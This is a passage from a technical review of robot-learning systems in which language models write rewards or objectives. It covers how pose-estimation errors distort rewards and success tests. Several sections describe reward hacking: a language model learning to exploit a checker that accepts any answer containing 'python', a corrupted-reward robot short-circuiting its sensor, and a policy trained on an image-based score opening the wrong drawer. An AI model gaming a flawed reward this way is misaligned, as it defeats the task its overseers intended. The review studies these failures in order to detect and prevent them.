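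In CoRAL, pose estimates were a bigger problem than estimates of mass and friction. Cicek and colleagues tested a simulated task in which the robot pushes a cutting board to the edge of a table and picks it up. With estimated poses and refined estimates of mass and friction, the robot succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Using the true mass and friction made no difference, but using the true poses raised the result to 7, and using both raised it to 8. With 10 attempts per condition, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the researchers' observation that the pose estimator lost track of the board when the gripper covered it.

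The two results are compatible because CoRAL can correct a bad estimate of friction, while Objectives as Policies keeps its first estimate. If the board moves less than CoRAL's planner predicted, the language model can raise its estimate of the board's mass or friction. Four rounds of correction reduced the average friction error from 0.14 to 0.06.

On a real arm, CoRAL succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts across six tasks, but a motion capture system replaced its camera-based pose estimator, so the results do not show how well it works with estimated poses. In simulation, Cicek and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model estimate the poses, and the robot failed all 60 attempts.

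### What people or software must still supply in advance

None of these systems works from camera images alone. The planners and policies still rely on information that someone measured, scanned or assumed beforehand.

| System | Shape of the objects | Objects' positions on the real robot | How objects respond to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPoser | Visible points only | Detector and tracker | Mostly ignored |
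| ReKep | Visible points only | Point tracker | Grasped objects move with the gripper |
| IKER | Scanned meshes | FoundationPose | Simulated, with varied mass and friction |
| CoRAL | Known models | Motion capture | Simulated, with estimates corrected during the task |
| Objectives as Policies | Meshes reconstructed from images | FoundationPose | Simulated, with mass and friction guessed from appearance |

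A mesh lets the planner simulate contact with an object's whole surface, including the side the camera cannot see, but errors in the mesh carry over into the simulated contacts. SAM 3D has to infer the hidden side, so a grip that looks firm in simulation may depend on a surface the real object doesn't have.

Systems that combine object positions from a camera with the robot's joint data also need to know exactly where the camera is and which way it points. If its recorded angle is wrong by half a degree, an object 1 metre away appears about 9 millimetres from its true position. This error matters less when an objective compares two objects in the same image, as in stacking cubes. It matters more for grasping, because the gripper's position is calculated from the joint angles and does not shift with the object's measured position.

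### What points and poses cannot express

An objective based on a single keypoint can reward the wrong result even when the camera tracks the point perfectly. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a policy that had to place a bottle on a plate by moving one keypoint along a path. When the vision-language model chose a keypoint on the upper half of the bottle, the policy often laid the bottle on its side because this brought the point closer to the plate.

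One point fixes an object's position but leaves its orientation free. Two points still allow it to rotate about the line between them. Three points not in a line fix the full pose, which is why IKER prompts GPT-4o to use all the matching keypoints.

Some goals depend on force rather than position. The library in Objectives as Policies has terms for whether objects touch but none for how hard, so its programs cannot specify a constant pushing force. CoRAL's language model can write an objective for constant force because the arm's own sensors measure force. In tests on the real arm, CoRAL kept the force close to 5 newtons and succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts.

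Liquids are harder still. When ReKep's robot pours tea, the constraints put the spout above the cup and set the angle of the pot, but they do not involve the tea itself, so an empty pot or an overflowing cup would also satisfy them. The score for Eureka's Kettle task had a similar gap, even though its simulator included balls that stood in for water. ReKep's keypoints do not measure the liquid, so a better constraint would need another sensor, such as a scale under the cup, or a vision system that can judge how full the cup is.

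## When the reward itself is computed from estimated state

Systems such as VoxPoser and Objectives as Policies compute their objectives from camera data while the robot moves, so an error in an object's estimated position can make the objective wrong even if its code is correct. Rewards have the same problem when a robot trained in simulation keeps learning in the real world, and when software has to decide whether a task is finished.

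### Where real robots compute a reward

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes a robot that learns on hardware to pick up an object. Its reward has three terms:

- a penalty for the distance between the gripper and the object, which the software locates by its colour and a depth camera,
- a bonus for a firm grasp, which the software infers when the gripper tries to close but something stops it,
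- a larger bonus for holding something more than 7 centimetres above the robot's base.

Only the first term needs a camera. The two bonuses rely on the robot's joint sensors, which do not show what the gripper is holding. A gripper that closed on the wrong object would receive the same bonuses, and only the distance penalty would lower its reward.

In Objectives as Policies, estimated poses also determine when a stage ends. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot return to an earlier stage, so if a wrong pose ends a stage too early, the program has no planned way to recover.

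### How accurate the pose estimates are

In *You Only Touch Once*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to measure the errors of FoundationPose, the pose estimator in several of the systems above. They tested it on four objects, including a drill and a model avocado, both with a clear camera view and with a person's hand covering more than half of the object. They also tested their own method, which uses two touch sensors and no camera.

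| Method | View | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationPose | Clear | 5.5 mm | 5.4° |
| FoundationPose | Mostly covered | 83 mm | 86° |
| Touch sensors | Clear | 3.4 mm | 3.6° |
| Touch sensors | Mostly covered | 3.5 mm | 3.6° |

When the hand blocked the view of the object, FoundationPose's estimates were of little use, and in one example the estimated position moved from the drill to the hand. Ye and colleagues were comparing FoundationPose with their own method and chose a severe test, but other groups that use FoundationPose on robots report the same weakness and have added checks for it.

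*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) tracks an object's pose 30 times a second. It compares the outline predicted from the estimated pose with the outline in the camera image, and restarts the estimator if their overlap falls below 10% of their combined area. This catches only large errors, since two square outlines 10 centimetres wide must be offset sideways by about 8 centimetres before their overlap is that small. *HARBOR* (2026) uses a more detailed comparison of colour and depth, but runs it only twice a second. If the estimate goes wrong between checks, a reward program would use the wrong pose until the next one.

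Accuracy also depends on the model of the object. *UA-Pose* (2025) reports that FoundationPose did considerably worse with models generated from a single image, even when their shape was good, because the surface looked wrong on the sides the image did not show. Any6D needs no ready-made model and can cope with some occlusion. *Any6D* (2025) shows examples of it tracking a cracker box while a robot gripper handles it, but these are pictures with the estimated outline drawn on them and do not give the error in millimetres.

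### What pose errors do to a success test

One of Eureka's two-handed tasks, in which one hand throws an object to the other, counts as a success when the object is within 3 centimetres of its goal. Suppose a camera system had to run this test on an object exactly at its goal. If the errors along the three axes are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, the object passes a test with threshold d with probability

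P = erf(x/√2) − √(2/π) · x · exp(−x²/2), where x = d/σ

and erf is the error function, which most mathematical software includes. With errors of 2 centimetres per axis, x is 1.5 and P is 0.866 − 0.389, or about 48%. With errors of 1 centimetre, P is about 97%. FoundationPose's errors in a clear view are small enough for this test, but its errors behind a hand are far too large.

The orientation test in Eureka's hand tasks is stricter, requiring the object to be within 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) of its target. If the camera system's estimate is always 10 degrees off, the test rejects every perfect rotation and accepts only objects that are 4.3 to 15.7 degrees off in the opposite direction. Even in a clear view, FoundationPose's average rotation error is 5.4 degrees, almost as large as the tolerance. If such errors were random and equally large about all three axes, the test would accept only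 about 58% of perfect rotations.

A constant error also changes what a policy learns. Let g be the goal, p the object's true position and b a constant position error. The measured position is p + b, so a reward for being close to the goal is highest when

p + b = g, or p = g − b.

The policy that maximises the measured reward therefore places the object at a distance b from the goal. This does little harm if b is 2 centimetres, because the object is still within the 3-centimetre threshold, but if b is 5 centimetres, the policy with the best measured score fails the real task every time. More training will not help, because it only makes the policy reach the wrong position more reliably.

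### Random errors mostly slow learning

If the errors in a reward average out to zero whatever the robot does, every policy's average reward stays the same, and so does the best policy. But the learning algorithm needs more trials to find it, because each trial is less informative.

Random position errors have a more complicated effect on a pass-or-fail test, because they make it reject some successes and accept some failures. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give a formula for this in a review of 58 studies, mostly about training language models with automatic checks. If the test rejects a share ρ⁻ of successes and accepts a share ρ⁺ of failures, the difference between their average scores shrinks from 1 to

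J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

For the throwing task with errors of 2 centimetres per axis, ρ⁻ is 0.52. An object that lands 5 centimetres from the goal passes about 6% of the time, so if every failure landed at that distance, J would be 0.42. Successes would still earn more reward than failures on average, but the difference would be less than half what it is without estimation errors. At J = 0, the score would contain no information about success, and below 0, failures would earn more on average.

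Learning can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J alone does not predict the result. None of these experiments involved robots.

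Even random errors can cause problems when a robot gets many chances to pass. In the example above, the object 5 centimetres from the goal has a 6% chance of passing a single check, but a 72% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent checks. If one pass is enough, a policy could learn to hold an object near the goal and wait. Requiring five passes in a row would prevent this, but a perfectly placed object would then succeed only about 2.5% of the time.

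### A policy can learn to seek out errors

Errors that depend on the state are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to reach the states where the error raises its score. Suppose a reward program gives points for moving an object to a goal, and the pose estimate jumps to the robot's hand whenever the hand covers the object. The robot could earn the points by covering the object and then moving its empty hand to the goal.

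Gupta and Joshi describe a clear case of this with language models, in which researchers deliberately made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. In the same study, the model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the problem mathematically. They write the observed reward in state s as

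R̂(s) = C_s( R(s) ),

where R(s) is the true reward and C_s describes how the sensors or software distort it in that state. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the highest possible reward.

They prove that if any distortion is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) but the distortion makes the observed reward the same. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

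Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the number of distorted states does not prevent large losses. In one example, at most two states are distorted and most states have a fairly high true reward. A robot that maximises the observed reward can still lose almost all of the true reward, and so can one that tries to infer the true reward. With 100 states that might be distorted, the long-run loss can reach 99% of the maximum reward. These are worst cases, and a typical robot would probably do better, but they show that a robot needs some independent information about where its reward is wrong.

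### An experiment with a camera-based reward

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in robot policies. They used Robometer, which is a neural network rather than a reward program, but it also has to estimate from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy that was meant to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the wrong one, and trained it further in simulation. Some runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and others used the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer was open. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table.

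| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact simulator state | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer's score raised the policy's success rate but also nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer. The difference in wrong-drawer openings between the last two rows is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

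Robometer was fairly good at telling successes from failures overall, because most failures involved little progress and received low scores. But it could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one. In the simplest version of Luo and colleagues' explanation, training changes the frequency of each outcome according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

where β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. In simulation, the original policy opened the right drawer in about 17% of attempts, the wrong one in 14%, and neither in 69%. Suppose the first two outcomes score 0.6 and the third scores 0.2, with β = 0.4. The new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Both kinds of opening become more common at the expense of attempts that achieve little.

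A reward can therefore encourage a mistake without scoring it higher than success, as long as the mistake scores higher than what the policy would otherwise do. Before any training, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict results in a second task, stacking a cube. In the arrangement where they expected a problem, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. It did not rise in the other two.

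To fix this, they rendered each simulated attempt again with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. On the real arm, the resulting policy opened the right drawer in 18.3% of attempts and the wrong one in 10.8%. The fix needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can put the objects back and render new images.

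### Averaging over uncertain poses

The simplest way to reduce random error is to average several estimates. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error. In the throwing example, this would reduce it from 2 centimetres to 1 and raise the pass rate for a perfectly placed object from 48% to 97%. Collecting four estimates at 30 a second takes about 0.13 seconds, and the object has to stay still during that time.

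A program can also average the reward over all the poses the object might have. This average is R(h, a), the reward of an action given a history, but here the program has to compute it. With errors of 2 centimetres per axis, a measured distance of 2.9 centimetres passes the 3-centimetre test and one of 3.1 fails, although the difference between them is much smaller than the error. If all positions were equally likely before the measurement, the averaged rewards would be 0.25 and 0.22.

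Averaging the reward over possible poses can also discourage a robot from covering the object, because the average falls as the pose becomes less certain. This works only if the estimator can measure its own uncertainty. *WALDO* (Pakdamansavoji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in this direction by keeping several candidate poses, ranked by confidence. The reward program has to run once for each candidate, and averaging does not remove an error that all the candidates share.

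Averaging readings can be misleading when the same errors repeat across them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, using reward machines, which divide a task into stages and move between them when events are detected. In one example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from a worthless mineral.

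Suppose the robot believes that a certain square has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig as a new, independent chance, its estimated probability of having found gold after k digs is

1 − 0.7ᵏ.

Treating each dig as an independent 30% chance of finding gold gives a probability of 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The true probability stays at 30%, because digging in the same square again doesn't change whether it contains gold. In the experiments, a policy that relied on this calculation kept digging in the same square. In another task, a robot that had to clean a kitchen often stayed outside it while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

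Li and colleagues address this by training a network to estimate the current stage from the whole history, so that it can learn which readings repeat the same mistake. In simulation, this worked about as well as knowing the true events. But for each of their three larger environments, they trained the network on 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct stages, and they used the true reward to train the policy. Those labels and that reward might not be available on a real robot.

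Errors are also harder to correct when a stage is final. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines a version of reward machines in which one state stands for success and another for unrecoverable failure. If the software treats every detector reading as correct, one false reading can end the task.

### Looser thresholds

Engineers can also make the success test more tolerant. This helps if failed attempts usually miss by a wide margin, but it can do harm if many are near misses. The table shows how often an object would pass at different thresholds, with errors of 2 centimetres per axis.

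| Threshold | At the goal | 5 cm away | 10 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 48% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 4.5 cm | 83% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 6 cm | 97% | 55% | 1% |

If failed throws usually land 10 centimetres away, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 centimetres doubles J from 0.48 to 0.96. If they usually land 5 centimetres away, J is 0.42 at both thresholds, because the looser test accepts more successes but also as many more failures. In that case, a threshold of 4.5 centimetres raises J to 0.59.

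Loosening the threshold is a poor way to correct for a constant error in the state estimate. If the estimated rotation is always off by 10 degrees in the same direction, doubling the tolerance to 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) lets perfect rotations pass. But the test then accepts actual rotation errors of up to 21.5 degrees in one direction and only 1.5 degrees in the other.

Everitt and colleagues propose a different kind of tolerance, called quantilisation. The robot picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of going to the one with the highest. In their simplest setting, if the observed reward is distorted in at most 0.1% of states, the loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward. The robot gives up some reward even when its sensors work properly. Everitt and colleagues say their general version is unsuitable for practical use.

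### Extra sensors and a second look

Touch sensors can provide an object's pose when a hand blocks the camera. Ye and colleagues' method was more accurate than FoundationPose even when the camera had a clear view, but it needs a model of each object and 20 real touches per object for training. It also works badly when the two sensors press from nearly opposite sides, as they would in an ordinary two-fingered gripper, so Ye and colleagues mounted them on separate arms. The sensors can't provide the object's pose after the robot lets go.

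Everitt and colleagues show that a robot can learn the true reward if it can check each state from somewhere it knows to be reliable. Otherwise, it needs more than twice as many viewpoints as could be wrong. If one could be wrong, three are enough, because the two correct ones form a majority. A robot could meet the first condition by moving its hand out of the way before the camera checks the object, but this takes time and the robot gets no score during the movement. Extra cameras cost money, and they may all fail on the same transparent object.

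*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, recommends that during training as well, researchers score each attempt with both the checker used for training and others that the policy has never trained against. A policy that has really improved should score well on all of them. Researchers would have to repeat this comparison throughout training, because the checkers receive different data as the policy's behaviour changes.

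### Simulating the sensor errors

Engineers can look for these problems before using a real robot. They can add errors to the simulated poses given to the reward program, train a policy with that reward, and use the exact state to check what the policy does. Luo and colleagues' experiment works this way, with simulated camera images instead of poses. A search like Eureka's could do the same by computing each candidate reward from the inaccurate poses and the fitness function from the exact ones. The fitness function would then reject reward programs that a policy had learned to exploit.

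The main difficulty is simulating the right errors. Adding random noise to every position is easy, but it leaves out errors that depend on what the robot does, such as the estimated object position jumping to the hand. Running the real pose estimator on simulated images would capture more of these errors, but at 30 estimates a second, one copy would take about 58 days to process the 150 million steps that Text2Touch uses for a short training run. Engineers would need many copies, or a faster model of the estimator's errors based on measurements from the real robot.

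## Does it matter that the reward reads state the robot cannot see?

The table compares ten systems in which a language model writes the objective. The controller is the trained policy or planner that runs on the robot.

| System | What the objective uses | When it runs | What the controller uses | How the robot gets this | Results on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | Object and robot positions | While the robot moves | The same | Joint sensors, object detector, depth camera | 22 of 30 attempts |
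| Text2Reward | Object poses, grasp checks, surface points | In training | Joint angles, gripper and object poses | Joint sensors, image segmentation, depth camera | Two cube tasks, no success rate |
| Eureka | Any variable in the environment code | In training | Mostly exact state | Only a simulator supplies it | One preliminary hopping test |
| DrEureka | Torso speed and height, cube or ball position | In training | Joint data; for the walking robot, also the direction of gravity | Built-in sensors | Walked, turned a cube, balanced on a ball |
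| Text2Touch | Exact object pose, fingertip contacts | In the teacher's training | Joint and touch data | Joint sensors, cameras inside the fingertips | 1.18 to 1.37 rotations per trial; 0.99 with a human-written reward |
| VoxPoser | Object positions and surfaces | While the robot moves | The same | Detector, tracker, depth cameras | 44 of 50 attempts |
| ReKep | Keypoints | While the robot moves | The same | Point tracker, depth camera | 31 of 70 attempts |
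| IKER | Keypoints, force | In training | Gripper and object poses, keypoints, targets | Joint sensors, FoundationPose | 26 of 40 attempts |
| CoRAL | Object poses, contact forces | While the robot moves | The same, plus estimates of mass and friction | Motion capture, the arm's own sensors | 46 of 60 attempts |
| Objectives as Policies | Object poses, contacts | While the robot moves | The same, plus guesses of mass and friction | FoundationPose, a vision-language model | 32 of 40 attempts, with programs that had worked in simulation |

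The success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Eureka mentions the hopping test only briefly, as an early example of a policy that moved from simulation to a real robot. All of Eureka's other results are from simulation.

### The argument that it is harmless

An engineer who lets a reward program use anything in the simulator can defend the choice with three premises:

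1. The reward runs only during training.
2. Training takes place in a simulator, which supplies exact values.
3. The policy can learn to act on real sensor data alone.

If all three are true, the robot never needs the hidden values. Using them in the training reward does no harm either, because reinforcement learning averages the reward over all the situations the policy cannot tell apart.

Text2Reward, Eureka, DrEureka, Text2Touch and IKER use the reward only in training. The other five systems use their objective to plan while the robot moves, so the argument does not apply to them. IKER is a less clear case than it appears in the table, because GPT-4o's code also sets the target points that the policy needs on the real robot, and those points depend on estimated poses.

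All five systems that train a policy do so in simulation. Ma and colleagues call this a well-established route to real robots, and Heng and colleagues point out that simulated practice involves little risk or cost.

The systems differ most on the premise about sensor data. The policies from DrEureka and Text2Touch ran on hardware without any estimate of an object's pose. Those from Text2Reward and IKER needed a camera-based estimate, and most of Eureka's needed exact state. But engineers could change a policy's inputs without changing the reward.

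The hardware evidence for the argument therefore comes from two systems and four tasks: walking, turning a cube in a hand, balancing on a ball and turning objects in the fingertips. In all four, the robot stays in contact with what it has to control, unlike a robot that has to find a cup on a table. None of the ten systems combined a generated reward that reads exact state with a real-world policy that works directly from images, although the 2017 work on asymmetric actor-critic training did this with a human-written reward.

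### What the authors of image-based rewards object to

Researchers who compute rewards from camera images often cite reliance on state as the main weakness of reward code. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) says that reward-code methods usually need the environment's code and exact low-level state, and that they struggle with complicated deformable objects. *GoalLadder* (2025) makes a similar point about environment code and "interpretable state representations". *VLM-AR3L* (2026) argues that privileged state and hand-built programming interfaces limit these methods in real-world settings where the robot relies on vision.

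Wang and colleagues replace the code with a vision-language model that receives two images and the goal in words, and picks the image closer to the goal. A neural network then learns a reward r that agrees with these choices. It predicts that image A is better than image B with probability

exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ).

If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probabilities to the choices the vision-language model made, without anyone having to list variables. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also works from images and an instruction, but its models output their judgments as text, which a simple program converts into a number.

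The objections combine several requirements, and the need for source code is the easiest to answer. Ma and colleagues say that Eureka needs only a list of the environment's variables, which an API (a programming interface) can provide if the code is unavailable. In their experiments, Sapora and colleagues gave their language model only example states from expert and other attempts, without the environment's code or a description of it. But they acknowledge that reward code in general may rely on a "potentially private interface such as the environment's full state".

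The reward code needs exact state during training, but this is a minor limitation when training takes place in a simulator anyway. Even Wang and colleagues, whose reward comes from images, simulated all seven of their tasks and gave their policies simulator state as input. In three of the tasks, they also used the simulator to make the robot's arm transparent so that the vision-language model could see the object clearly. They suggest that software could edit the arm out of real images, but they did not test this.

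The objection is much stronger when the reward has to run on a real robot, the setting Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues have in mind.

### Someone has to build the simulator and name the variables

Even in simulation, exact state is readily available only after somebody has built the scene. Heng and colleagues, who write reward code themselves, describe the need to build scenes as a major obstacle to training robots on a wider range of tasks. Experts have traditionally had to define each task, its objects and its reward, so a language model that writes the reward removes only part of that work. Xie and colleagues trained policies instead of using a planner partly because a planner would have needed a physics model that takes experts a lot of extra work to design.

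An image-based reward can do without a list of named variables, though a policy that trains in a simulator still needs the simulator. For a cube, the list of variables is short and comes almost automatically with the simulated object.

Cloth is the standard example of an object whose state can't be described with a short list of numbers. A simulator might represent a towel as a grid of 40 by 40 points, which is 4,800 coordinates. A reward for folding it diagonally could use the distance between two opposite corners, but a crumpled towel with those corners touching would score as well as a folded one. The reward needs more points to prevent this, and Wang and colleagues note that the relevant points can change from one folding task to the next.

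These results are weaker evidence against reward code than this suggests. Three of the tasks were folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling any. The benchmark already had a hand-written reward function for each, so such functions can be written in a simulator. Cloth folding was also the only task where training with the vision-language model's choices did not match training with choices based on the benchmark's reward. For that task, GPT-4V had to replace Gemini-Pro, which did poorly.

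Reward code can partly handle awkward objects too. Xie and colleagues' programs use points on a chair's surface, and ReKep's robot folds clothes using code that refers to keypoints from a camera image. Neither approach helps much with food, because whether an egg is cooked depends on heat and chemistry, which none of the ten systems simulates. An image-based reward might use the egg's appearance, but training in simulation would still require a simulator that models cooking.

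### Judging success on the real robot

On a real robot, reward code cannot be used to judge success unless the variables it reads can be estimated. Ma and colleagues accept this and propose an alternative to training in simulation: installing sensors in the real environment to measure the state, and writing the reward in terms of those measurements. They expect better state estimation to make Eureka more useful on real robots.

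*Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (2024) shows that a robot can learn effective policies in the real world from a reward based on noisy state estimates. The reward compares an object's desired state with an estimate from a detector, a segmentation model and a depth camera, much like those in VoxPoser. The same pipeline handled a chair, a long-handled dustpan and a paper bag. This is also evidence about rewards written by language models, because a generated program could use the same estimates.

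*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) suggests another way to tolerate a poor reward. It keeps a separate task reward and uses the learned one only for guidance, through a function Φ that scores how promising a state is. At each step, the robot receives an extra reward of

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the usual discount. If the robot moves to a state that Φ scores too highly, it gains points, but it loses them again when it leaves. Over a whole trial, with Φ set to 0 at the end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total from the same start, so mistakes in Φ can slow learning but do not change which policy is best. A program that runs on estimated poses could supply Φ. The robot would still need a reliable task reward, which in practice means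 a reliable test of success.

Image-based rewards are the obvious candidates for that test, but they also have to solve the perception problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked complete attempts well enough to select the good and discard the bad, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. None of the 27 gave a warning when it lacked the camera view needed to judge those conditions.

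Liang and colleagues conclude that how accurate a reward needs to be depends on how it is used. A model that only has to pick the better of two finished attempts can be fairly crude, but a policy that trains on the score has many chances to find errors in it. The robot in Luo and colleagues' experiment found such an error when it opened the wrong drawer more often.

*MARVL* (2026) shows that the reward from a vision-language model can fail to follow a simulated robot's progress even when the robot presses a button correctly. Wang and colleagues found that their vision-language model chose correctly between two images more often when one was much closer to the goal than when the two were similar. Exact coordinates are particularly useful near the end of a precise task, where small differences matter most.

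Researchers also defend reward code on other grounds. Xie and colleagues argue that neural reward models are hard to interpret and do not generalise beyond their training data. Sapora and colleagues value code because people can inspect and verify it. This is an advantage because anyone who knows quaternions can find the mistake in Eureka's reward for turning an object, whereas a similar mistake in a neural network would be spread over millions of weights. But reading the code does not reveal errors in the object's position as estimated from camera images.

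The paper on reward shaping describes an earlier comparison in which rewards based on the similarity between an image and a description matched the true task poorly. Reward code matched it better, but only worked where named variables could usefully describe the environment.

### Could a reward favour behaviour that requires exact state?

Another worry is that a reward with access to the simulator's full state will encourage behaviour that only a robot with the same access could carry out. The reward cannot do this directly if the policy trains on real sensor data, because a policy that lacks the hidden values cannot earn extra reward through behaviour that depends on them. The problem can still arise when a system chooses its reward by testing policies that receive the exact state.

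The earlier example of the solid and hollow blocks shows how. A light grip drops the solid block, and a firm grip dents the hollow one. Suppose a language model writes two rewards, one equal to the task score and another that gives −1 for a dent.

| Reward | Task score of a policy that knows the block | Task score of a policy that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a clean lift, 0.5 for a dent, 0 for a drop | 1 | 0.75 |
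| 1 for a clean lift, −1 for a dent, 0 for a drop | 1 | 0.5 |

A policy that receives the block's type as input always picks the right grip under either reward, so both rewards look perfect. Without that input, the policy has to use one grip for both types of block. Under the second reward, the firm grip averages 0 and the light grip 0.5, so the policy learns the light grip and drops every solid block. A search that tests only policies with exact state provides no basis for choosing the better reward.

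Eureka's search mostly tests policies that receive state the robot cannot see, and so does Text2Touch's, because it scores teachers rather than students. Engineers could avoid this by giving policies only the inputs available on the real robot during the search. If they use distillation, they could train a student for each of the best few rewards and compare the students, which takes much less compute than training more teachers.

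### The comparison that is missing

The most direct way to measure the effect of exact state would be to train the same policy twice on the same task with the same reward program, giving the program exact values in one run and estimates from a camera in the other. None of the groups behind the ten systems did this. Other researchers may have, but the closest experiments in the work on image-based rewards also change something else.

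Wang and colleagues came fairly close to testing this. They kept the task, the policy's inputs and the learning settings the same, and changed only the reward. In one version, the reward came from a vision-language model's choices between pairs of images. In the other, it came from choices based on the benchmark's own reward function, which has access to exact state. The vision-language model's choices led to equal or better results on six of the seven tasks.

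This suggests that exact state is often unnecessary for a useful reward, but the two versions also used different criteria for good behavior. On the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the vision-language model did better than the benchmark's human-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because that reward gave points for grasping the cube, which is not needed to push it. Such an advantage would not depend on how accurately either version measured the cube's position. The exact reward was also used only to choose between pairs, so the policy never trained on its actual values.

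GoalLadder's image-based method clearly beat an agent trained with the true reward on one task and nearly matched it on all the others. Here too, the agents learned from different rewards, rather than from the same reward computed from more or less accurate measurements.

*RoboReward* (2026) trained a real WidowX arm with rewards from a person, who judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and with rewards from vision-language models. It tested each policy 20 times per task. The person's rewards led to better results than the models' rewards, and more accurate models led to better policies. This is evidence that errors in a real-world reward reduce what a robot learns, but it does not test rewards based on exact state, because the person judged success by watching the arm.

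Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment compared exact simulator state with a score computed from images, but a neural network produced that score, and its errors differ from a pose estimator's. CoRAL's simulated test compared true poses with estimated ones, but the planner used the poses both to predict the physics and to compute its objective, so the test cannot separate the effect of pose errors on the objective from their effect on the predictions.

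Text2Reward's program for moving a cube would be a good first test case. Researchers could train several policies with the exact cube position in the reward, and several more with the position that a pose estimator computes from simulated camera images. All the policies would have the same inputs, and the simulator would use exact state to score them over thousands of attempts. On a real arm, researchers would need about 290 attempts with each type of policy to reliably detect a drop in the success rate from 80% to 70%. Most of the hardware tests in the table used between 10 and 20 attempts per task.

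The result would probably have little effect on training in simulation, where exact values are already available. This may be why none of these groups ran the experiment. It would be more useful to people who train robots on hardware, because it would show how much their policies could improve if they installed a motion-capture system instead of relying on a camera.
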